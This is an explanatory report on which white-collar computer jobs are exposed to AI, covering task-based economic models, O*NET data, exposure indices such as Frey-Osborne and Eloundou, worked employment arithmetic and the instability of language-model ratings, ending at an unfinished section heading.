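# AI and white-collar computer work: which jobs are exposed, and what the evidence shows

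## Tasks, jobs and what exposure means

White-collar computer work is paid work done mainly by handling information on a computer, such as the work of programmers, accountants, paralegals, customer-support staff and administrators. The older term "white-collar" also covers people such as physicians and sales directors, who spend much of their day with patients or clients. The narrower category matters for AI because the systems that have disrupted office work act on text, files and software, so they affect a job only through the parts done on a computer.

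A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to write, summarise, code and answer questions. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out work that takes many steps on its own. As of December 2026, the strongest agents can do a good deal of an office worker's daily work. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar and draft summaries in a document editor. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) report in *CoworkerBench* that models now approach or beat professionals on technical tasks. Reliability was a problem in their own test of everyday work in a simulated organisation, where the best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 50.0% all three times. Epoch AI, a research institute, has tested models on its own staff's work.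 Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria by which the institute would judge a human employee. Hong (2026) then tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none reached the employee standard.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management scholar Mollick (2026) writes that Anthropic's newest model "almost" matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He adds that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many. Economists have built a theory on this difference between a job and a task, which is one unit of work, such as preparing the monthly accounts.

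The theory's usual starting point is *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, in which Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) proposed treating work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation, passing on information or resolving a discrepancy. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Computers had already taken over many such tasks from bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators. Tasks whose rules nobody understood well enough to program were nonroutine, and they expected computers to make people more useful at these. For example, a lawyer does better research with a fast, complete search of the literature.

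In their formal version, output Q depends on routine labour R, computer capital C and nonroutine labour N:

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

In this model, computers can replace routine workers unit for unit, so when computers get cheaper, pay for routine work falls too. Cheaper computing also increases the total amount of routine work done, which makes each hour of nonroutine work more productive and leads employers to want more of it. As pay changes, some workers move from routine to nonroutine tasks.

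To test this, Autor and colleagues matched job descriptions from a government handbook, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, with census and survey records of American workers from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, routine work shrank and nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest. The shifts were small in the 1960s, before computers spread. Autor and colleagues estimate that their model explains 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998, and that almost half of that came from changes within occupations whose names stayed the same. Employment tables can miss these changes because they put a bookkeeper of 1970 and a bookkeeper of 1998 in the same row, though the two may have done quite different work. The study compares industries that chose to computerise more with those that chose to computerise less,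 so it cannot rule out every other cause.

Technology also creates work. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) contrast the displacement of labour by machines with a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks appear where people have the advantage, raising demand for labour. Data scientists and app developers do work of this kind. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer from industry-level data that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity growth slowed.

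*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews a version of the task model in which a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The firm can't substitute one task for another, because the product needs them all. A car, for example, needs both a welded chassis and brakes. As AI improves or gets cheaper, firms give more tasks to machines. A firm may switch to cut its costs even when the machine is barely better than the person it replaces. Productivity then hardly rises, and the displaced worker is worse off. Economists call this "so-so automation".

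Epoch AI now partly automates basic chart-making, a task its staff used to do themselves. Hong and colleagues dropped the task from their test because one model, Claude Fable 5.1, produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. People still plan the research and design the harder graphics.

The 2003 paper's line between routine and nonroutine tasks is now dated. Autor and colleagues wrote that very few technologies could draw inferences, solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments, and they mentioned neural networks only in a footnote. Language models, which are neural networks, do all of these things. They learn implicit rules from vast quantities of examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore prefer to separate simple tasks from complex ones. They count a task as complex if it is demanding on at least three of four criteria: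 how much knowledge it requires, how clear its goal is, how far it depends on other tasks and how much context the worker needs.

### O*NET, exposure and kinds of use

To apply the task model to a whole economy, researchers need a list of tasks for every occupation. In the United States they use O*NET, a free database sponsored by the Department of Labor that covers 923 occupations and contains more than 19,000 task statements. The statements are linked to about 2,000 detailed work activities, which are grouped into 325 broader activities and then into 41 general ones. Researchers can use these shared categories to compare the work of different occupations, such as accountants and paralegals.

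For most occupations, O*NET's data come from people who do the job or from experts on it, and the ratings cover each task's importance, relevance and frequency. The August 2026 release updated these ratings for 205 occupations (O*NET, *What's New?*, 2026), so most of the ratings are older. That is a problem because the tools of office work change every few months. O*NET also plans to add measures of remote work, digital collaboration and screen time, which would make it easier to identify computer-based jobs.

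Exposure is the degree to which AI could do, or help with, an occupation's tasks. If an occupation has twenty tasks and raters judge that a language model could do or speed up eight of them, its exposure is 40% in the simplest count. That count gives the same weight to a task that takes up every morning and one that comes up twice a year. Researchers can weight the tasks by O*NET's ratings, but none of those ratings measures hours, so 40% exposure doesn't necessarily mean 40% of the working week.

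Theoretical exposure is estimated by rating tasks against what AI is thought able to do, while observed exposure is measured from records of what people use AI for. Neither is a forecast of job loss. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize the prevailing measures for covering only whether automation is feasible and ignoring the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely it is and how fast it happens.

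An exposure score can also combine different uses of AI. In automating use, the AI does the task in the worker's place. For example, an agent reads a customer's complaint, checks the order and issues the refund. In complementary use, which some sources call augmentation, the AI helps a worker who still does the task, perhaps by drafting a reply that she corrects and sends. These labels apply to tasks, and neither use is always good or bad for jobs. Automating one task can make the whole job more valuable, as when accountants stop copying figures and spend the time advising clients. Complementary use can eliminate jobs if five support workers with AI drafts can answer the letters that used to take six.

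### Beginners and experienced workers

Two people in the same occupation may fare differently. Some of what an office worker knows is codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, such as tax rules, the grammar of a programming language or the standard form of a lease. The rest is tacit knowledge, which a worker gains only by practice. An experienced auditor may sense that a set of accounts is wrong before she finds the incorrect entry. Autor and colleagues took the idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

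A language model learns largely from text, so it acquires mostly codified knowledge. A new graduate's knowledge is also mostly codified, but a colleague with fifteen years in the job has experience that nobody wrote down. On this reasoning, AI competes with beginners, while for experienced workers it takes over drafting and looking things up and leaves more of the week for judgement. Hong and colleagues found an instance of this gap at Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of the institute's graphic style to work from but still produced a cluttered graph, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one. The boundary can move, though, because a system that learns implicit rules from examples can pick up tacit knowledge that leaves enough traces in documents.

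Autor and Thompson, as summarised by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, argue that AI's effect on a job's pay depends on whether it changes the expert or the non-expert tasks. If AI removes the non-expert tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and the wage premium rises. If AI makes the expert tasks easy, more people can do the job and the premium falls, though more of them may find work in it.

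Beginners can gain the most from AI in an experiment and still be the workers an employer does without. In their review of controlled experiments, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that inexperienced and weaker workers tend to gain most from AI on simple tasks, while results on complex tasks are mixed. Part of the novices' gain may come from people who hand in the AI's answer unchanged, which the reviewers take as a sign of automation more than of learning. Novices in these experiments have already been recruited, but a manager who notices that a novice mostly forwards the AI's answer may decide not to hire that person. The fear that employers will do without beginners is behind the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, and behind the close attention to young workers' employment in exposed occupations.

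### From time saved to jobs: a worked example

Occupations with the same exposure to AI can gain or lose jobs, and a simple calculation helps explain why. If AI halves the time on tasks that fill 40% of an occupation's hours, those tasks fall from 16 hours to 8 in a 40-hour week. The same output then takes 32 hours, so in a full week each worker produces 40/32 = 1.25 times as much, or 25% more.

Suppose that output per worker rises by 25%, labour is the only cost, and prices fall in step with costs. Each unit then sells for 1/1.25, or 80%, of its old price. How much more customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant, sales grow by a factor of 1.25^e. The number of workers is sales divided by output per worker, so employment changes by a factor of 1.25^e / 1.25, or 1.25^(e − 1).

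With exposure at 40% in every case, employment falls by about 11% at e = 0.5, stays level at e = 1 and rises by 25% at e = 2. Payroll processing might be near the low end, since a firm has to pay its staff once a month however cheap the service gets. Custom software might be near the high end, if many small businesses would commission it at a lower price. Both examples are guesses.

The totals can also hide a shift between people. Assume now that beginners do all the tasks that AI speeds up, that experienced staff do everything else, and that both earn the same. For an occupation that starts with 100 workers, the arithmetic gives:

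| Elasticity e | Output | All workers | Beginners | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 | 22 | 67 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 2 | 156 | 125 | 31 | 94 |

At e = 1 the occupation still has 100 posts, but beginners' posts fall from 40 to 25. The number of beginners' posts falls unless e is above about 3.1. Because beginners earn less than experienced staff, the actual saving, price cut and extra sales would all be smaller than in the table.

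The example assumes that workers can fill the freed hours with more of the same mix of work, but a bottleneck task often prevents this. In one of the workdays that Barres and colleagues simulate, a television programming director has to find an advertiser a new slot. The email is easy to write, but the sales manager must approve the slot first, and writing the email faster does not speed up the approval. Even without such waits, if AI did the exposed tasks instantly, the other 60% of the hours would remain, so output per worker could rise by at most 67%.

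Checking the models' output also reduces the gain. Hong and colleagues note that a person still has to evaluate the output and fix each mistake. If that takes half of the 8 hours saved, output per worker rises by 11% instead of 25%.

Adoption is slow and uneven. If firms that work in the old way still produce half of the occupation's output, and prices follow the average cost, employment at e = 0.5 falls by about 5% rather than 11%. Prices may not follow costs, however. A firm that keeps its prices unchanged and takes the saving as profit sells no more than before, so it needs 20% fewer workers, whatever the elasticity.

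The example also leaves out two factors that favour workers. It includes no new tasks, and it ignores spending from higher incomes, which may create jobs in other industries. But it also ignores the transition, when displaced workers can face unemployment and find that their skills do not match the jobs on offer, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out.

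## How many jobs are done on a computer

A software agent affects only the parts of a job that are done on a computer, so the number of jobs done entirely on a computer is the most that agents could take over completely. Official employment figures do not include this number. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), American employers had 155.5 million people on their payrolls in May 2025, in about 830 occupations, but the figures do not show how people spend the day. The figures also omit the self-employed, such as freelance designers and bookkeepers. Researchers have instead estimated the number from O*NET and job advertisements. Their estimates differ a good deal, mostly because the researchers count different things.

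### Jobs that people could do at home

The most influential count comes from the first weeks of the pandemic, when Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* how much of the American economy could continue during a lockdown. They assumed people could do an occupation's work at home unless answers in two O*NET questionnaires suggested otherwise.

One questionnaire covers working conditions. Dingel and Neiman used it to rule out an occupation if the average respondent used email less than once a month, or dealt with violent people, risked infection or risked minor cuts and burns at least once a week. They also ruled it out if most respondents worked outdoors every day, or if the average respondent spent most of the time walking or running, or wearing protective equipment. The other questionnaire covers work activities. They also ruled out an occupation if respondents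 rated any of these as very important: general physical activity, moving objects, controlling machines, driving vehicles, repairing or inspecting equipment, or working directly with the public. Accountants pass every test, but nurses are ruled out because they risk infection and lorry drivers because they drive vehicles.

Dingel and Neiman then calculated the share of employment in the occupations they had not ruled out. These occupations accounted for 37% of American jobs and 46% of all wages, which implies that the average job in the group paid about 45% more than the average job outside it. The group included about 80% of jobs in professional and technical services, but only about 4% in hotels and restaurants. If the overall share was still 37% in May 2025, it would come to about 57.5 million jobs.

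They also applied the classification to 85 other countries and found that the share is lower in poorer countries. It is below 25% in Mexico and Turkey and above 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom. This comparison assumes that people in the same occupation do the same tasks in every country. An office clerk in a poorer country is more likely to work on paper, so the true gap is probably wider.

Even for remote work, 37% is a ceiling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics noted in 2020 that it was far above any recent estimate. The classification is also all or nothing, so an occupation with one requirement that rules out working from home counts the same as one that is entirely manual. *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) instead judged O*NET's work activities one at a time and gave each of 740 occupations a score equal to the share of its activities that people could do at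 home. The researchers found it hardest to judge activities that people can do at home in one industry but not in another.

### Jobs in which people use computers

Where a worker can sit is an indirect test of computer work. O*NET also tests for it directly by rating how important "working with computers" is to each occupation. The definition covers programming, setting up functions, entering data and processing information. On a scale of 0 to 100, the *Computer Programmers* profile lists a rating of 98.75, and the *Computer User Support Specialists* profile lists 94.50.

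A cruder measure, from government surveys, is whether people use a computer at work at all. In October 2003, 77 million Americans did, or 55.5% of those employed. The share would surely be higher now, but the measure would still treat a programmer the same as a warehouse worker who scans parcels into a terminal.

*Digitalization and the American workforce* (Muro, Liu and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2017) combined O*NET's computer rating with a rating of how much knowledge of computers and electronics a job requires. It converted both to a common scale, weighted them equally, and called an occupation highly digital if it scored above 60 out of 100. By that standard, 4.8% of American jobs were highly digital in 2002 and 23%, or about 32 million, in 2016. Most of the rise came from existing occupations that took on more computer work. The score for construction managers, for example,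 rose from 17 to 60.

The threshold for "highly digital" is lower than it sounds. A job reaches it with a knowledge level of 5 out of 7 and a computer rating of 3 out of 5, which O*NET labels "important". The table shows some of the 2016 scores beside the Bureau's job counts. The count of office clerks comes from *The Largest-Employment US Occupations and What They Pay* (Wagedex, 2026), which republishes the Bureau's data.

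| Occupation | Jobs, May 2025 | Digital score, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources specialists | 912,000 | 60 |
| Sales managers | 637,000 | 60 |
| Elementary school teachers | 1.4 million | 58 |
| Registered nurses | 3.4 million | 55 |
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 55 |
| Construction labourers | 1.1 million | 17 |
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.3 million | 23 (home health), 14 (personal care) |

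Software developers, at 94, and financial analysts, at 73, scored far higher than any job in the table. Car mechanics scored 55, the same as nurses and office clerks. Mechanics run diagnostic software on a laptop and nurses look up records at the bedside, so computer skill matters in both jobs, but of the three, only clerks spend most of the day on files. A count of "digital jobs" based on these scores therefore includes a lot of physical work.

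In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI identified computer-based occupations by their tasks instead of skills. They needed the list for the GDPval test, which measures how AI performs on complete assignments from professional work. They had GPT-4o, a language model, label every O*NET task as digital or not digital, and counted an occupation as predominantly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, by weight, were digital. A task's weight is the average of O*NET's ratings of its frequency, importance and relevance, each divided by its maximum.

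The weights, like the ratings behind them, are a poor guide to how much time people spend on each task. A task done once a year, with top marks for importance and relevance, gets a weight of (1/7 + 5/5 + 100/100)/3, or 0.71. A daily task with an importance of 3 and a relevance of 80 gets (5/7 + 3/5 + 80/100)/3, or 0.70. An annual task can therefore count as much as a daily one, which may be part of the reason that registered nurses are classed as digital, along with concierges, recreation workers and the first-line supervisors of police. Patwardhan and colleagues checked their labels against an older classification of tasks, and digital occupations came out high on analytic and interpersonal work and low on manual work. That supports the general ordering of occupations, but it doesn't show that nurses belong in the digital group.

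*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) applies a stricter filter, also with GPT-4o as the judge. The filter keeps a task only if the occupation mainly involves computers, a person can finish the task on one, and the task comes up more than once a month. That leaves 287 of O*NET's 923 occupations, or 31%, but only 2,131 of its 18,796 tasks, or 11%. The remaining occupations have about seven tasks each, compared with an average of twenty in the full database. Some of the missing tasks are rare or lack a label that the filter needs. Others presumably involve a meeting, a site visit or a piece of equipment, even in jobs done mainly on a computer.

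### Jobs that employers offer as remote

Job advertisements show how much remote work employers are willing to allow. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) measures an occupation's openness to remote work as the share of its advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one remote day, pooling the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The data come from Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, who trained a small language model on 30,000 human judgements of job-ad text and used it to classify nearly 600 million advertisements. The model is 98% accurate, whereas a search for key phrases can wrongly count "work from home care facilities" as an offer of remote work.

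Hansen and colleagues find that about 3.5% of American job advertisements offered remote work in 2019 and about 9 to 10% in mid-2026. In the United Kingdom the share is now nearly 17%. These numbers are far below 37% partly because an employer may allow remote work without advertising it, or may prefer to settle it at interview. Advertisements also cover only new openings, and existing employees may have more freedom to work remotely.

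The newer data show that home working is more common in the occupations that Dingel and Neiman classed as suitable for it. An average of 16% of American advertisements in those occupations offered it in 2025, compared with 4% in the others. But within the suitable group the share ranges from 0.05% to 59%, and employers in the same industry who are hiring for the same occupation differ widely in how often they offer it. Hansen and colleagues conclude that remote work is often a choice about how to run an organisation rather than a technical fact about the job. The same caution applies to AI, since two firms with identical software may divide the work differently.

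Lambert and Schindler compared their ranking of occupations with a widely used index of exposure to language models and found a rank correlation of 0.77 across 683 occupations. Software developers, accountants and management consultants are near the top of both lists, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. Because the lists overlap so much, Lambert and Schindler propose remote work as a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. The lists still differ considerably, with about 40% of the variation in one ranking unaccounted for by the other.

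### Why the count is an outer limit

An agent that acts only through software can't do all of a job that requires hands or a physical presence, so the 37% is a rough ceiling on the share of jobs that today's agents could take over completely. Robots would raise that ceiling. The figure is rough because Dingel and Neiman's rule on dealing with the public doesn't separate conversations across a counter from those by phone or chat, which an AI system can now hold.

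Many jobs under the ceiling are far from being handed over to AI, because work that can be done anywhere may still depend on a particular person. The Bureau counted 1,066,670 project management specialists in May 2025, and Patwardhan and colleagues class the occupation as digital. Nearly everything a project manager produces is a file, such as a schedule, budget or weekly status report, and a language model can draft all of them. But suppose a supplier writes to say a part will arrive three weeks late. The manager remembers that when this supplier says three weeks, the delay is really five. She thinks the client will accept it if he hears before Friday, and she knows an engineer who could rearrange the work and owes her a favour. She calls all three, gets them to agree, and updates the schedule in ten minutes.

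An agent could rewrite the schedule just as well. To do the rest, it would need to know history that nobody wrote down and have permission to commit the firm's money and reputation. Patwardhan and colleagues left most of this out of GDPval. They excluded tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, communication between people, proprietary software or personally identifiable information, and they put the full context for each task in the prompt. The project manager's job meets their test for digital work, but the tasks omit much of what she does.

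Of the 3.4 million registered nurses in the United States, 56% work in general hospitals. Dingel and Neiman's count of jobs that can be done at home excludes all registered nurses, because tasks such as dressing a wound must be done in person. But nurses also write patient notes, summaries for the next shift, care plans and discharge instructions, and a language model can draft these from the medical record or from speech.

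If this writing takes a quarter of nurses' hours and AI halves it (both figures are guesses), AI would save an eighth of all nursing hours, equal to the work of 425,000 nurses. That is more labor than AI would save by doing the entire job of all 324,230 of the country's claims adjusters, examiners and investigators, who work mostly on computers. A hospital that is short of staff would probably spend the saved hours on patients, so the saving need not eliminate any nursing jobs. But a count of remote-capable jobs includes none of this work, even though AI could do it.

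## Ratings of what language models could do in each occupation

A count of computer-based jobs leaves out the paperwork nurses do and includes the phone calls project managers make. Researchers therefore score the work within every occupation, from roofers to actuaries, for theoretical exposure. Most of the scores in use today date from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but the best-known number in the field is older.

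### The 47% estimate and its revision

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They trained a statistical classifier on those labels, using nine O*NET ratings of things that machines did badly, such as working in cramped spaces, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The classifier estimated the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, and the 47% is the share of employment in those above 0.7.

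This method assumes that everyone with the same job title does the same work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn dropped that assumption in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017). They used survey answers about individual workers' tasks, and the estimated share of American jobs at high risk fell from 38% to 9%. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but most of these clerks also work in groups or deal with people face to face, which helps to explain the drop.

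The experts of 2013 also misjudged which tasks would resist automation. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, reports that they expected most creative, social and non-routine mental work to resist automation. Newer ratings put writing, analysis and reasoning among the most exposed tasks.

### Matching AI applications to abilities

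Felten, Raj and Seamans did not try to predict automation. Their index, which they revised several times between 2018 and 2023, measures how far AI overlaps with the abilities that a job requires. They chose ten applications of AI, among them image recognition, translation, speech recognition and language modelling. O*NET describes each occupation by 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. Felten and colleagues paid people on a crowdsourcing site to judge which applications relate to which abilities, and from the answers they gave each ability an exposure score, A. An occupation's score is an average over its abilities:

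exposure = Σ (A × L × I) / Σ (L × I)

Here L is the level of the ability that the occupation needs and I is how important the ability is to that occupation. Jobs that depend on reasoning and comprehension score high, while those that depend on strength and balance score low. In the 2021 version, genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries ranked highest, and dancers and fitness trainers ranked lowest. In 2023, Felten and colleagues counted only language modelling, and telemarketers and university teachers of English, history and law rose to the top.

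The score has no natural unit, so it can rank actuaries above dancers but can't measure what share of an actuary's week AI might take over. The judgements are also about abilities in general, so nobody considers the particular tasks that actuaries do.

### Whether AI could halve the time

Most later work uses ratings that start from tasks. They come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. In the title, the first "GPTs" stands for generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and the second stands for general-purpose technologies, like the steam engine.

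Eloundou and colleagues judged whether a language model could cut the time needed for each of 19,265 O*NET tasks by at least half, with no drop in quality that the recipient would notice or care about. They assumed a worker of average skill with a laptop. A task has direct exposure if a chatbot alone would be enough, and software-dependent exposure if it would take additional software that someone could plausibly build on top of the model. All other tasks are unexposed. Repairing faulty products on an inspection line is unexposed because more than half of the work must be done by hand. An allergist's prescribing is software-dependent because a model can suggest a diagnosis and write the prescription, but a doctor still has to decide.

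They calculated three scores from these labels. The scores differ only in how much they count software-dependent tasks. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks of equal weight, of which three are directly exposed, four are software-dependent and three are unexposed. α leaves out the software-dependent tasks, so it is 3/10, or 0.3. β counts each of them as half a task, so it is (3 + 0.5 × 4)/10, or 0.5. ζ counts each of them as a full task, so it is (3 + 4)/10, or 0.7. The table compares this example with the results for the whole economy.

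| Score | Credit for software-dependent tasks | Ten-task example | Average occupation, human raters | Average occupation, GPT-4 | Workers with half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | None | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 3% |
| β | Half | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 19% |
| ζ | Full | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 49% |

The most quoted result is that about 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed. This result uses the half-credit score, and 10% is a low threshold. The ten-task occupation would reach it with one directly exposed task, or with two that need software nobody had yet built.

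Eloundou and colleagues had the tasks rated twice, once by people and once by GPT-4. They labelled the plainly physical activities themselves and hired contractors who had experience of reviewing OpenAI's models to label the rest. They acknowledge that these raters knew the models better than the occupations. The people and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed 80.8% of the time. But each labelled only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who assigned that label at random at the same rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of labels was only 0.22 for direct exposure and 0.59 for the half-credit score. The two sets matched more closely when the researchers averaged the tasks within occupations.

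### The top and bottom of the ranking

On the half-credit score, the human raters gave their highest scores, all above 80%, to survey researchers, writers, interpreters and public relations specialists. GPT-4 ranked mathematicians first, at 100%, followed by blockchain engineers, court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks. On the full-credit score, the human raters labelled 15 occupations as fully exposed and GPT-4 labelled 86, including accountants and legal secretaries. Thirty-four occupations, such as dishwashers, short-order cooks, stonemasons and athletes, had no exposed tasks on any measure. Some rankings look odd, such as animal scientists in the human raters' top five. Barbers also scored fairly high, which Eloundou and colleagues attribute to ignoring how important each task is.

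Earlier automation mostly took over routine tasks from lower-paid workers, but the new ratings show more exposure in better-paid jobs. In the ILO's comparison, wages have a correlation of −0.56 with Frey and Osborne's risk scores, +0.42 with the Eloundou scores and +0.54 with Felten's. The OECD policy brief *AI and Employment* lists business professionals, managers, scientists, engineers and lawyers among the most exposed. In Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings, the average half-credit score is 0.47 for occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree and 0.10 for those that require no qualification. Exposure is highest in jobs that take two to four years of preparation, such as database administrator, and slightly lower in jobs that take longer, such as lawyer. Scores are higher for occupations that rely on writing and programming and lower for those that rely on science and critical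 thinking.

The reversal does not extend to clerical work. Frey and Osborne gave office and administrative support jobs one of the highest average risks of any major group, and the newer ratings also place them among the more exposed.

An occupation's score can understate how much AI affects the people in it. The ILO brief maps occupations by the work activities they share and finds that accountants, paralegals and financial analysts are in a dense cluster. If accountants lose work, some will apply for jobs in auditing or compliance, so people in those jobs will face more competition even if AI does none of their own tasks.

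### Other raters and other countries

Researchers can reapply the rubric with any model. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang had GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, apply a version of it. They averaged the occupational scores over each listed firm's workforce to get a score for the firm, then examined how share prices moved after ChatGPT's release.

Because O*NET covers only American jobs, the ILO's global index uses the international classification of occupations. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) asked workers which tasks AI could automate, compared their answers with those of international experts over several rounds of discussion, and used the results to build an AI assistant that scores the tasks in the classification. They sorted the exposed occupations into four levels of exposure. One in four jobs worldwide has some exposure, as does one in three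 in high-income countries. In high-income countries, 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's are at the highest level, largely because women hold more of the clerical jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 5.5% of jobs are highly exposed in high-income countries, compared with 0.4% in low-income ones.

Surveys of workers draw on people who know the job, but the ILO brief warns that workers often misjudge what a technology can do because they fear it or don't know it well.

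### A model as the judge

In most of these ratings, a language model judges what language models can do. GPT-4's labels for accountants, for example, reflect what it learned in training about accounting and AI, not observation of accountants at work. A different model can therefore give very different ratings. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the Eloundou rubric and the same tasks to three newer models and found that the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The estimates ranged from 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks, according to Northwestern University's article on the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51% that way. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, and Google's Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower.

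Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, propose giving the models evidence on which to base their ratings. With the usual method, more than 20% of the labels changed when they changed only the setting that controls how random a model's output is. When they gave the models relevant news articles, research abstracts and facts about each workplace, the same change altered fewer than 1.6% of the labels. Five people reviewed 200 tasks on which the two methods disagreed, and their majority vote favoured the evidence-based label in 70% of cases.

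A stable label can still be wrong, and the five judges came from the researchers' own group. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi later repeated the exercise with seven models in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) and no longer treated such comparisons as evidence. They gave the models the documents along with instructions to break each task into steps and find the one that takes the most time. This lowered the average task score from 0.465 to 0.311 but did not consistently improve the ranking of tasks. There is no independent measure to show whether the lower scores are right.

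Averaging ratings from many models evens out errors peculiar to one of them, but not errors they all share. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about its own index of British jobs. The models probably all learned from the same articles about AI and work, so if those articles exaggerate what AI can do, the nine models can give similar ratings that are too high.

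### Old capabilities and old task lists

The Eloundou scores describe the technology of early 2023. Under the rubric, raters assumed a model that could take in about 2,000 words of context and knew no facts from the past year. Such a model needed extra software to summarise a long report or look something up on the internet, but ordinary chatbots now do both. In the ten-task example, if all the missing software now exists, all three scores become 0.7. The half-credit score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 even though the occupation's work is the same.

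Newer ratings are higher for some tasks and lower for others. The 2026 rubric in *Who Counts as Exposed?* assumes an agent that can browse the web and use office software. In Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, GPT-4 labelled 41.4% of tasks as software-dependent, but the seven newer models, when given evidence, put only 12% to 24% in that group. They moved some of the rest to direct exposure and many to no exposure. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), by contrast, newer models score tasks about 0.1 higher on average than older ones.

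The credit for software-dependent tasks has an even larger effect. Mouchel and colleagues counted the American workers in occupations with a score above 0.5 while varying that credit:

| Credit for software-dependent tasks | 2023 scores (GPT-4), millions of workers | Seven newer models with evidence, millions of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
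| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With the 2023 scores, the number of exposed workers can be 5.5 million or 74.1 million, depending on a weight that Eloundou and colleagues set at one half by judgement. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the weight, because it expresses how much unrealised potential should count today. Henseke and colleagues nevertheless tried to infer it from which workers report using AI. Their main model gave about a third, with a margin of error that includes one half.

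Despite these problems, people still use the old numbers. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces them through studies from 2024 to 2026 and finds that these studies often leave out the caveats Eloundou and colleagues attached.

Better raters would still be rating the tasks that people do now. The ILO brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their work because offices stopped using typewriters. No machine ever took over aligning keys or repairing ribbon mechanisms, so raters would have given those tasks low exposure scores. A task with a high score may also vanish without AI ever doing it, because a firm reorganises the work around it.

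### Tasks in a sequence

The scores add up tasks as if they were independent. Suppose the ten tasks in the earlier example are steps in preparing a client's accounts, and AI could do the seven exposed ones. If those seven are consecutive, an agent can do them in a single run and hand the work back once. If the three unexposed tasks are steps three, six and nine, the agent works in four stretches, and a person has to take over, check the work and pass it back between stretches. The full-credit score is 0.7 in both cases, but the first arrangement saves more time.

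Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build a theory on this idea in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. As Lund and colleagues summarise it, AI carries out chains of neighbouring steps, and firms then regroup the remaining steps into new jobs. Which jobs are at risk therefore depends on the order of the tasks as well as on how many are exposed. Eloundou and colleagues themselves wrote that if a list of tasks is not a valid description of how people do most of their work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

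### Whether the rankings hold up

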